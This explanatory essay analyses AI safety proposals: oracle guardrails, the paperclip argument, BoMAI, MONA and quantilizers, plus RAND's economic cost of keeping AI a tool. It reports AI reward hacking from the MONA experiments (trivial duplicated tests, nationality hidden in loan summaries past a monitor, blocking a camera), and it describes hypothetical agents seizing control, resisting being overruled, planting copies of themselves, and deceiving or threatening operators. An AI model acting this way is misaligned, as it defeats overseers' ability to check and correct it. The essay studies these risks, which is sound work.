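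To remove the second source, the proposal requires training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may not reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the actual or predicted effects of its answers. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of publishing its own forecasts. If it forecasts a drop in infections and infections rise, developers may add that observation to the data for a later training run, but they may not select a version because its forecasts led to the fewest infections.

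A system like this does nothing by itself. A surrounding program, the scaffold, sends it questions and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, asking how likely a specified harm, H, would be with the answer released and with it withheld. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so the scaffold would withhold the answer at a threshold of 0.5 but release it at a threshold of 1.

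The scaffold also handles forecasts that affect what they predict. It looks for a number that remains correct once people have read it, whereas the counterfactual oracle ignores the effect of being read. In the cholera example, both 700 and 5,000 would qualify, and the choice between them determines whether another 4,300 people fall ill. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to make such choices by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Choosing between futures still involves some agency, but a program that people can read makes the choice.

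### What the 2026 paper proves

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. Dangerous here means that using the Predictor behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers have set, compared with withholding every answer. The theorem states that at any point in training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

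Suppose all the Predictors that could exist at the start of training are sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. In every band the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R, so the share over all bands together can't be higher. The paper describes the theorem as algebra once the limit C is granted. How much safety the theorem provides depends on how strong the reasons are for thinking that R and C are small.

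They argue for R on the grounds that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms a hundred healthy users. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve about a hundred critical replies to each user, or ten thousand in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all ten thousand would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

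The independence is doubtful, because a Predictor that wrongly considers growing reliance on a chatbot harmless could approve all ten thousand replies. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R therefore has to include cases like this one, and they have not yet shown that R is small for any specific scenario.

For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal towards harm, so any concentration of dangerous Predictors would be an accident. A toy example in the paper shows that the condition rules out much steering, but not all. A counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds. Consequence-invariance treats 5 and −5 alike, so it excludes a Predictor that drives the counter towards 5 from both sides. It still allows one that keeps driving the counter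 back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

Nobody can currently compute R or C directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. It is also hard to verify from a Predictor's answers that its training was consequence-invariant, though the authors think developers could design a training objective that is consequence-invariant by definition.

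The safety case also requires that an ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because a thousand answers that each add an acceptable risk may together add an unacceptable one. "Ideal" also means faithful to the data, so if no record mentions that a local factory's waste reacts with chlorine, even an ideal Predictor may approve a chlorine dose that poisons people.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems outside the scope of their result, including misuse of an honest Predictor, harm from ordinary mistakes, training data chosen to cause harm, questions designed to trick the system, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of one. They specify what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. The paper is best read as a plan for building an oracle, with a precise account of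 what still needs proof.

### Asking for the best plan

Suppose the cholera authority has a Predictor of this kind, and an official types "give me the best plan". The Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so it can't reply with a plan. It can give the probability that infections will fall below a hundred a week if crews clean the wells in a certain order. Officials who have drafted five plans can enter each one and compare the results. But twenty wells can be cleaned in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. To find the best one, somebody has to write a program that generates candidates, queries the Predictor about each and keeps the one with the highest probability.

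The Predictor and that program together have the three parts of a planner: a model, a goal and a search. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and note that a whole system may be agentic even when its Predictor is not. Under the 2024 definition, the combination would count as a long-term planning agent if its goal extended far enough into the future. The separation still helps, because an auditor can read the goal in the program instead of inferring it from the system's behaviour. But it doesn't improve the goal, so flushing dirty water downstream would still score well under the ninety-day goal.

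Searching also makes the Predictor's rare errors matter more. The paper's accuracy argument allows for the Predictor to be overconfident on a small share of questions. If it badly overrates one plan in a million, officials who ask about five plans of their own will almost certainly not come across an overrated one. But a search through a billion candidates will include about a thousand of them, and because it selects the plan with the highest score, it may well select one of these. The guardrail could catch the error, but the guardrail is the same Predictor and may overrate the plan too.

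Armstrong described a further problem in a short 2014 post, *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan makes the most effective use of the resources of the person who asked for it, and the AI is one of those resources. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. At the cholera authority, where officials take six hours to approve each truck, such a plan might have the system dispatch the trucks directly, and this might well be more effective.

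The plan could also give the AI control less openly, by recommending a new control program for the pumps that contains a copy of the AI. The authority could forbid plans that give the AI more control, and Bengio and colleagues list loss of human oversight among the harms a guardrail could check for. Both remedies depend on a person or the Predictor detecting such a plan when it takes an unfamiliar form.

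Genewein and colleagues go further and question whether oracles are ever distinct from agents. They argue that an oracle answering questions in a world that persists between questions is already an agent, one whose only actions are pieces of text. It has less control than an agent with robots or a bank account, and it acts more slowly. This description is correct, since Monday's answer influences what people do on Tuesday and what they ask on Wednesday. But it doesn't show that every oracle steers events, because a thermometer also affects what people do. The danger comes when a reward, a search program or a customer's choice between products selects answers for their effects. A Predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues require would not have such a reward.

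A system also doesn't need access to the outside world to plan. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it has autonomous control in pursuit of a goal, access to an environment, or both. A system that breaks a goal into parts, writes its own intermediate questions, revises its plan and decides when to stop meets that definition even if it doesn't interact with anything outside itself. Many systems now in use have both properties. They pursue the goal in a user's question while they inspect and change files, run tools and search the web, so asking one a question may start an agent.

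An official who receives a printed plan can still refuse it, which is valuable when the plan is short. Anyone at the authority can check an order to send twelve trucks to twelve wells. But the merits of a fifteen-year plan to rebuild the sewers depend on thousands of predictions that no official can verify. A superintelligent planner would also have the most to add to long plans.

### What the world-model theorem implies

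A good predictor and a good planner both need to know how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove one direction of this connection. They consider an agent that receives a goal and must reach it through a sequence of up to *n* smaller goals. They assume that its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then work out how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

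√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when *n* is 11 and about 7 points when *n* is 101. So an agent that can handle longer sequences must contain a more accurate model of its world, even if nobody built one into it.

The proof works by making the agent choose between two goals when it can't achieve both. If it usually picks the one more likely to succeed, its choices reveal what it has learned about the odds. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that can either repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer. If the robot goes straight for the engineer, this suggests it has learned that its own repair is less likely to succeed. Enough of these choices can be combined into a model of the agent's environment.

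The theorem shows that a competent agent must have a model of the world. It doesn't show that any system with a good model must be an agent, and an oracle might have an excellent model and no goals. The theorem also assumes an idealised environment that has a finite number of states, follows unchanging rules and is fully visible to the agent. A city with cholera meets none of these conditions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover nothing useful about the environment from the choices of agents that care only about the very next step.

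But the theorem is relevant to how much work it takes to turn an oracle into an agent. Of a planner's three parts, only the model needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, and a capable oracle already has one. Someone who obtains the oracle only has to add a goal and a search program. They may be able to write both in an afternoon, though making the search efficient could take much longer. A law that permits powerful oracles but forbids powerful agents would therefore let developers build the most expensive part of the forbidden system.

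### What people must refrain from doing

An oracle's operators can turn it into an agent without changing the oracle itself. To prevent this at the cholera authority, nobody may connect the oracle's answers to the pumps or to the software that dispatches trucks. Nor may any programmer write a loop that asks the oracle for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. A clerk who copies each answer into the dispatch system without reading it creates a slower version of the same loop.

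Officials also have to limit what they ask. They may ask which wells contain bacteria, or what would probably happen under a plan they drafted themselves, but they may not ask for the best plan, either directly or by asking every hour what to do next. This restraint is the hardest to define, because a series of harmless factual questions can amount to a request for a plan. A person who asks about four hundred wells and then cleans the worst one has let the oracle's answers determine the decision, yet most people would call that an ordinary use of information. To keep a real choice, the authority would need staff who can work out a tolerable plan without the oracle, and it would have to keep paying them even in years when they seem unnecessary.

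The developer also may not give the system a memory that lets it pursue a goal from one question to the next. Nor may the developer choose between two versions based on which one's advice led to better results or more satisfied customers, although companies routinely compare products this way. Bengio and colleagues would treat such a choice as a forbidden training signal, even if the developer never changed the reward or looked inside the system.

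The operators of a counterfactual oracle must also leave hidden answers unread. In some weeks, there will be an outbreak and the computer will hold a good forecast that officials aren't allowed to see. They would then have to manage without it, and without asking a neighboring city for its oracle's forecast.

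## Planning with goals limited in time, place or effort

Restricting an AI's goals still allows the real-world planning that an oracle's operators have to avoid, but not every small goal makes that planning safe.

### The ten-paperclips argument

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gives a well-known counterexample, retold in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter. An agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

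Suppose the goal scores 1 if at least ten paperclips exist at the end of the week and 0 if they don't. The expected score then equals the probability of success. The agent makes ten paperclips in an afternoon and estimates that probability at 0.999, since it may have miscounted or somebody may take one. If it also took over the building, installed cameras and made thousands of spares, the probability would rise to 0.9999. That would add only 0.0009 to the expected score, but stopping would add nothing, and the score doesn't include harm to anyone who was using the building. Cutting the risk of failure by another factor of ten would add 0.00009. As with the agent that guards its camera, each further gain is smaller but never zero, so stopping never scores higher.

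A penalty on effort would create such a point. If the penalty were 0.0002 for each step towards more control, the agent would still take the first step but not the second. At 0.001, it would take neither. But the designers would have to define effort so that the penalty applies to every way of gaining more control. If talking a guard into handing over his keys didn't count as effort, the agent would still have a reason to do it.

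The people who can cancel the order are part of the remaining risk. If there is one chance in 2,000 that the owner changes her mind and melts the paperclips down, she accounts for half of the 0.001. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent gains something by making people less likely to overrule it, for almost any goal it treats as settled. Clark also reports the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's objection that randomly chosen desires bias an agent only weakly towards such choices, and that the odds of it acting to preserve itself are no better than even. Clark answers that the direction of the incentive doesn't depend on how the desires were chosen, but concedes that its size is an open question. The paperclip arithmetic likewise shows that the agent has a reason to take control, but any real drawback to doing so might outweigh a gain of 0.0009.

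Another idea is to make the system stop at "good enough". *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post, proposes that the system should minimise the computing time it takes to find a plan with a 90% chance of success. A plan with a 99.99% chance would score no better, so the system would have no reason to search for it. However, the rule doesn't exclude a takeover plan that is quick to find. The post also raises the concern that the system could submit a copy of its own code, with the time limit removed, as its plan. Such a copy might be quick to write and very likely to produce the paperclips.

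The reading group's summary mentions short time horizons as a further remedy, because effort spent gaining power brings benefits only later. Three designs that use either this idea or the idea of "good enough" are detailed enough to analyse.

### An agent sealed in a room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit a reinforcement learner in both time and place. The design, which predates Michael Cohen's proposed ban, is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence ("myopic" means short-sighted), and it works in episodes:

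1. A human operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer, and the door locks.
2. At each step, the agent prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button. This ends the episode immediately, and any steps that remain get a reward of 0.
4. Only then does the door open, and the operator can tell other people what the agent wrote.
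5. The next episode begins when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

If an episode has *m* steps, numbered from 0, then at step *j* the agent maximises

V = E[r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{m−1}]

Here r_j is the reward at step *j*, and E is an average over possible futures, as before. The sum stops at the end of the episode, so rewards from later episodes don't count.

Suppose the operator stays for an hour and gives sixty rewards. The agent may understand how to gain control of the city's banks, but it could only do so through the operator, who would first have to leave the room, and by then all sixty rewards would already have been given. This protection requires both the room and the deadline, since an agent with a one-hour deadline and an internet connection could do a great deal in that hour.

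In the room Cohen and his co-authors describe, the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If either vacuum fails during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. According to the paper, the operator would face much less danger than a coal miner, and the cost would be well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

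Even with a perfect room, the problem from the camera example can arise with the computer's memory. The agent might suspect that its reward is whatever the memory holds, even if somebody alters the memory afterwards. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later tampers with the computer.

The paper's solution makes the agent sceptical of such hypotheses from the start. Each of the agent's models of the world is a program with a limited amount of working memory, ℓ cells, for predicting what happens during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. Before the agent has seen any evidence, it gives each model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells make a model's starting weight about a thousand times smaller. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door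 opens needs few cells. A model that tracks how the agent's words change the outside world during the episode should need more, and so starts with a much lower weight.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on any effects the agent's actions have outside the room. Their safety theorem is that the probability that the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has three steps. A strong enough memory penalty eventually excludes models that need more memory than a true model of the world. By assumption, any dangerous model that is accurate enough needs more memory than a true one. The agent's model becomes accurate with experience, so in the long run it must be benign.

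The theorem needs several assumptions besides the sealed room:

- The agent's list of possible models includes the true one. The list must therefore be enormous, and the paper calls the algorithm "wildly intractable".
- Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory during an episode than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and there is little evidence for it. The paper looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful programs for larger tasks tended to use larger neural networks. The widest layer had 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers, and 400 or 1,600 units for two walking robots each described by 24. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter.

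The theorem also puts no bound on how long "eventually" takes. Informally, the authors expect the agent to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but it is less reassuring for a system built on a language model, which has learned about the outside world from text before it enters the room.

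A separate theorem covers the agent's usefulness. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and the agent asks for this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, the mentor takes over less and less, and the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The paper predicts that the agent will do far better than any human, but labels this as speculation.

The agent can still earn a high reward for a wrong answer, because it benefits from convincing the operator, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. The authors suggest asking in the next episode for the best argument against the proposal, and they consider such deception a fault that people can safely correct by trial and error. That is safe compared with human extinction, but a convincing, faulty plan for dosing chlorine could still poison people. The agent might also threaten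 the operator with a disaster outside the room to get a higher reward. The authors think this threat would be weak, because the operator could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

When the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast asked whether people could just build this, Cohen replied, "I don't know about 'just,' but we can build that." He must have meant the room and the episodes, since nobody could run the paper's algorithm. He added that because such an agent is closed off from the economy, it couldn't interact with it at high frequency.

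In the cholera city, an official would carry in case counts and maps of the pipes, spend an hour with the agent and come out with a plan. The agent couldn't send nurses to a new cluster at three in the morning, and it would have no figures newer than the official's visit. The authority would also give up rewarding the agent for results. The agent's score would depend on how good the plan looked to one official during that hour, not on whether infections then fell.

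The setting to relax is the length of the episode. Extending it with the door still shut changes little, but the authority could let it run for a week after the official leaves and base the final reward on that week's cases. The agent would then have a reason to find a plan that works, but also to influence everything else that affects the case count, including the people who do the counting. An accurate model of its reward could no longer be benign, so the safety theorem wouldn't apply.

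### Approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), keep the short-sightedness without the sealed room. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. A person who checks each step separately can easily miss such a hack.

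Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action for its immediate reward, r₀, and for the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with someone's judgement, so each action scores

r₀ + A₀

Here A₀ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without observing its results. The system can still learn plans that take months, but it relies on the overseer's foresight. If a first step is useful only because it sets up a trick that the overseer hasn't thought of, the step earns no extra approval, so training doesn't favour it.

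Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. At each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the present state, the present reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. The overseer works during training, so the finished system can act quickly by itself.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings.

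**Writing code with tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers initially prompted the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. For a problem that required a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on independent tests that neither had seen.

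**Judging loans.** A model summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher than that, although a monitor almost never caught a mention of nationality. They had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the change. The researchers ran each method five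 times.

**Blocking a camera.** In a game on a 4 × 4 grid, an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an honest agent scores once. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's published data for agents trained with neural networks. The ordinary agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agents never blocked it and played as intended in 99.9% of games. The original team also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the cheating disappeared.

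These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but the conditions were favourable. The two language-model settings have only two steps each. In the camera game, the approval came from a program that had already worked out the intended solution, and no overseer of a superintelligence would have such a program. The one-step agent played as intended less reliably when noise was added to the approval.

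How much MONA reduces performance is harder to measure. In the loan setting, the agents lost only the reward that came from using nationality. In the coding setting, they lost reward but wrote better code. The researchers expect a real loss when a strategy is good for reasons that the overseer can't see. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In theory, the loss depends on the overseer's foresight. An overseer with perfect foresight would produce the best possible behaviour, and an expert who scores each action by how well she could continue from there would get a system at least as good as she is.

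Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend training today's systems this way, because people can still catch and correct most reward hacking. They also stress that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding setting, for example, an agent could store the expected answer to each test in its code. A developer therefore has to keep each step smaller than the smallest action that could do serious harm, and nobody knows how small that is for a superintelligence.

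For the cholera city, developers could train a system on simulated outbreaks while epidemiologists score every order for its long-term value. Once in use, the system could dispatch trucks all night, which the boxed agent can't do. It could also hold back antibiotics to prevent resistance in the fourth month, because epidemiologists understand why that matters. But it wouldn't learn to treat a reservoir that every expert considers irrelevant, even if an unmapped channel connected it to half the city's wells.

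A user who wanted more from such a system could relax the approval rule. Farquhar and colleagues describe six rules, in roughly decreasing order of safety. At the health authority, they would look like this:

1. The epidemiologist approves an order if it would help her to finish the job herself.
2. She approves it if she expects it to help the system finish the job, without watching what the system does next. The main experiments used approval of this kind.
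3. She asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market. The forecasters may foresee that a trick will score well, and report the high score without mentioning the trick.
4. She plays out the rest of the outbreak herself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the order by the result.
5. The system plays out the rest in a simulator, and she scores the order by the result.
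6. The system plays out the rest in the real city, and she scores the order by the infections that follow. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

An extra experiment with the loan data shows that the cheating can come back even when the agent still looks only one step ahead. The researchers scored each summary by having another model, which they didn't train any further, make the decision from it. This resembles the fourth rule and looks like a careful way to measure whether a summary is useful, but the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to use nationality without any sign that it was doing so.

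Developers can also let the agent count a few steps of real reward before the approval takes over. In the camera game, this made the agent better at finishing the task but also more likely to cheat. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed some of these extra steps to perform well.

Heath, an independent researcher, has begun testing an overseer that is itself a trained model. The best version never blocked the camera, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes the failures mainly to too little training, since these small pilot runs used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to score with two. An authority that had paid for such a system would have a strong motive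 to try the fourth rule.

### Choosing at random among the best ordinary plans

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed, limits how hard a system searches. It doesn't need a short horizon. It needs a description of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans that experienced health officials would draft, and how likely each plan would be. It works as follows:

1. Rank all these plans by how well the system expects them to serve the goal.
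2. Keep the best plans, down to the point where together they make up a fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to how likely an official would be to draft it.

With *q* at 0.01, this is like collecting 10,000 drafts from officials, keeping the best 100 and drawing one from a hat.

The random draw limits the risk. Let p(a) be the probability that an official would draft plan *a*, and let h(a) be the harm to expect from it, which is zero or more. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it picks each of them with probability p(a)/q. It picks all other plans with probability 0. No plan's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q, and the same holds for the average harm:

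expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) · h(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a) · h(a)

The last sum is the expected harm when an official drafts the plan. If one in a million such plans would poison the water supply, and *q* is 0.01, the risk is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. It reaches that level only if all the poisonous plans rank in the best 1%. A system that always took the top-scoring plan would have no such limit, because if a scoring error put a poisonous plan first, the system would choose it every time.

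The same arithmetic limits the benefit. Suppose a plan would end the outbreak in a week, but an official would think of it only once in a billion drafts. Even if that plan ranks first, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of picking it. The city gets a plan that one of its best officials might have written on a very good day, and gives up nearly all the plans that only a superintelligence could invent.

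A user could get more by making *q* smaller:

| *q* | Share of ordinary drafts the plan is drawn from | Highest possible risk of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of them | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | the best 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | the best 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | the best 1 in 1,000,000 | certain |

The limit also depends on what counts as one choice. Suppose the water becomes poisonous only if three particular orders follow one another, and an official would give each of them one time in a hundred. The official would give all three in a row once in a million times. If the quantilizer chooses whole plans, it gives all three at most once in 10,000 times. If it chooses each order separately, and each of the three happens to score best at its turn, it gives all three every time. An authority that wants fast control would prefer to choose one order at a time, and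 would lose most of the protection without changing *q*.

Somebody also has to justify the figure of one in a million. To be 95% confident of it from records alone, the authority would need about three million official plans, none of which had poisoned anyone, and no city has that many. A model that imitates officials could generate three million drafts, but the drafts may contain errors that no official would make, and the quantilizer could make those errors a hundred times as likely. Farquhar and colleagues reject quantilizers as a general answer for similar reasons. They think it is hard to choose the right *q* and the right description of ordinary behaviour.

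### How the settings loosen

Relaxing any of these settings would usually improve the results the authority can measure within weeks, while the extra risk would go unnoticed for much longer. If the authority halves *q* from 0.01 to 0.005, the limit on the risk rises from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, and no official would notice the difference in a whole career. After seven halvings, the limit is about one in 78. Each halving could look reasonable at the time, especially if a neighbouring city had already done the same.

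An inspector could detect some of these changes more easily than others. The value of *q* is a number in a file, which the inspector can compare with the number in the licence. The end of the boxed agent's episode is also easy to check, because no reward should arrive after the door opens. MONA's approval rule is much harder to inspect because it depends partly on people's habits. If the epidemiologists start reading the morning's case figures before they score the previous day's orders, they have moved from the second rule towards the sixth, even though nobody decided to change anything and the written procedure is the same. The authority could require them to submit every score before the figures come out, but it would have to keep enforcing this even when waiting for the figures would obviously make the scores more accurate.

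The advice not to use MONA yet makes this harder. It is sensible while systems are weak, but developers who follow it now train their systems with real outcomes as the reward, which is the loosest of the six rules. To adopt MONA later, they would have to tighten the rule on systems that people already rely on and immediately accept worse measured results.

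## The economic cost of keeping AI a tool

A country that kept AI in a supporting role for decades might end up much poorer than one that didn't. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, October 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, estimates the difference by modelling two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people with their work but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do the work themselves at least as well as people, without supervision, and can multiply.

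Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes rather than forecasts. He also assumes that the agents in Agent World reliably do what people want, and that no accident, takeover or wave of unemployment interrupts growth. He therefore estimates what people would lose by giving up safe agents, which nobody yet knows how to build.

### How the model produces growth

Both worlds start with the same people, machines and technology, and their output depends on all three:

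Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

Y is annual output, or gross domestic product (GDP). K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. If there are as many agents as human workers and ω is 1, labour doubles, which raises output by about 57% at once and by more as investment in machines catches up.

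The human workforce grows by only 0.5% to 0.7% a year. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, C:

N = χ × C

where χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Society spends a fixed share of output on hardware, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year. More agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware, which runs more agents. After a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, agents also start to help make more agents, and χ itself rises as hardware gets cheaper. By 2045, hardware costs about 4% of its 2025 price, and this extra effect has multiplied χ by anything from 1.4 to 26.

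Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research too. One agent is worth 1 to 10 human researchers in the main text, but 1 to 20 in the table of parameters. The two also differ on how fast hardware loses value (10% or 15% a year).

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing a new combination from wide ranges each time, and compared the two worlds in every run.

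### What the simulations found

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and the median gap is 2.6 points. In different places, the report describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as about three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. None of these figures follows from the average growth rates. An economy that grows by 5.8% a year for twenty years ends up only about 2.1 times as large as one that grows by 2.0%:

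(1.058 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 2.1

Sytsma doesn't explain the difference, but it probably arises because he averaged very uneven runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Agent World grows 2.4 points faster in nine runs out of ten and 16.4 points faster in the tenth. The average gap is 3.8 points. Agent World's economy ends up about 1.6 times as large in the nine ordinary runs and nearly 20 times as large in the tenth, so the average ratio is about 3.4. In some of Sytsma's runs, Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 would raise the average ratio across a thousand runs by about 1.

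The "nearly four" is probably 3.6 rounded up. The "three" may come from a different comparison, since an economy growing 5.8% a year roughly triples in twenty years.

The median describes a typical run better. With a gap of 2.6 points, Agent World's economy would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. Tool World, growing at 2%, would reach that size about 25 years later. This loss is still large, but much smaller than the headline figure.

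In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster, by around 0.1 points a year. These runs have little hardware and few agents, which are hardly better than people. In Sytsma's equations, human researchers in Agent World get no help from tools, which would explain how Tool World can grow faster.

### Converting the gap into a price

To put a price on giving up agents, Sytsma asks how much Tool World would have to offer in other benefits, such as safety, to be as attractive as Agent World. He values a total output of *c* at

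u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ measures how strongly a planner dislikes uncertainty. When γ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *c*. Such a planner would accept a certain 2 in place of an even chance of 1 or 4, although the average of that gamble is 2.5. The higher γ is, the less the few spectacular runs count.

Tool World would need other benefits worth 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 with γ at 0.5, or 1.2 times with γ at 10. These are totals for the whole period to 2045, equal to 23% and 10% of Tool World's discounted output over those years. They are modest because Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to gain a clear lead in most runs, and Sytsma discounts later output by 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents. If the gap in growth continues after 2045, the benefits needed rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP.

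To weigh the price of giving up agents against the risk of a catastrophe, suppose for illustration that a catastrophe would cost as much as 40 years of GDP and that choosing agents adds a probability *p* of causing one. Agents and tools break even when 40 × *p* equals the price in years of GDP, which means an added risk of 3% for a price of 1.2 years and 7% for a price of 2.8 years. If the added risk is higher, tools are the better choice, even before counting the difficulties of moving to an economy of agents, all of which the model leaves out.

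Forty years of GDP is a low value for the survival of humanity, but it is more than output alone would justify. At Sytsma's discount rate and Tool World's growth rate, all future output is worth only 18 years of GDP today, so someone who cared only about output would accept a risk of 7% to 16%. Most people would also count the deaths. The 3% may be too high, because it uses the price for a planner who strongly dislikes uncertainty, and such a planner would give a catastrophe more than its proportional weight.

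Sytsma also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or roughly 5% a month. The method overstates the case for hurrying because it moves the whole path of growth forward by a year, including growth that has nothing to do with agents. By the same calculation, an economy without AI that grew by 2% a year would gain about 20% of GDP, so the part that depends on agents may be closer to 40%.

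### What the model leaves out of the comparison

Tool World does badly partly because, in Sytsma's equations, AI tools speed up research but never directly help other workers, such as nurses or accountants. He cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% in a range of occupations, but uses them only to set the boost to research. If tools eventually raised every worker's output by 60%, Tool World's economy would be about 60% larger, which is close to the whole gap in a typical run. Agent World would also get some of this gain, but less in runs where agents do most of the work.

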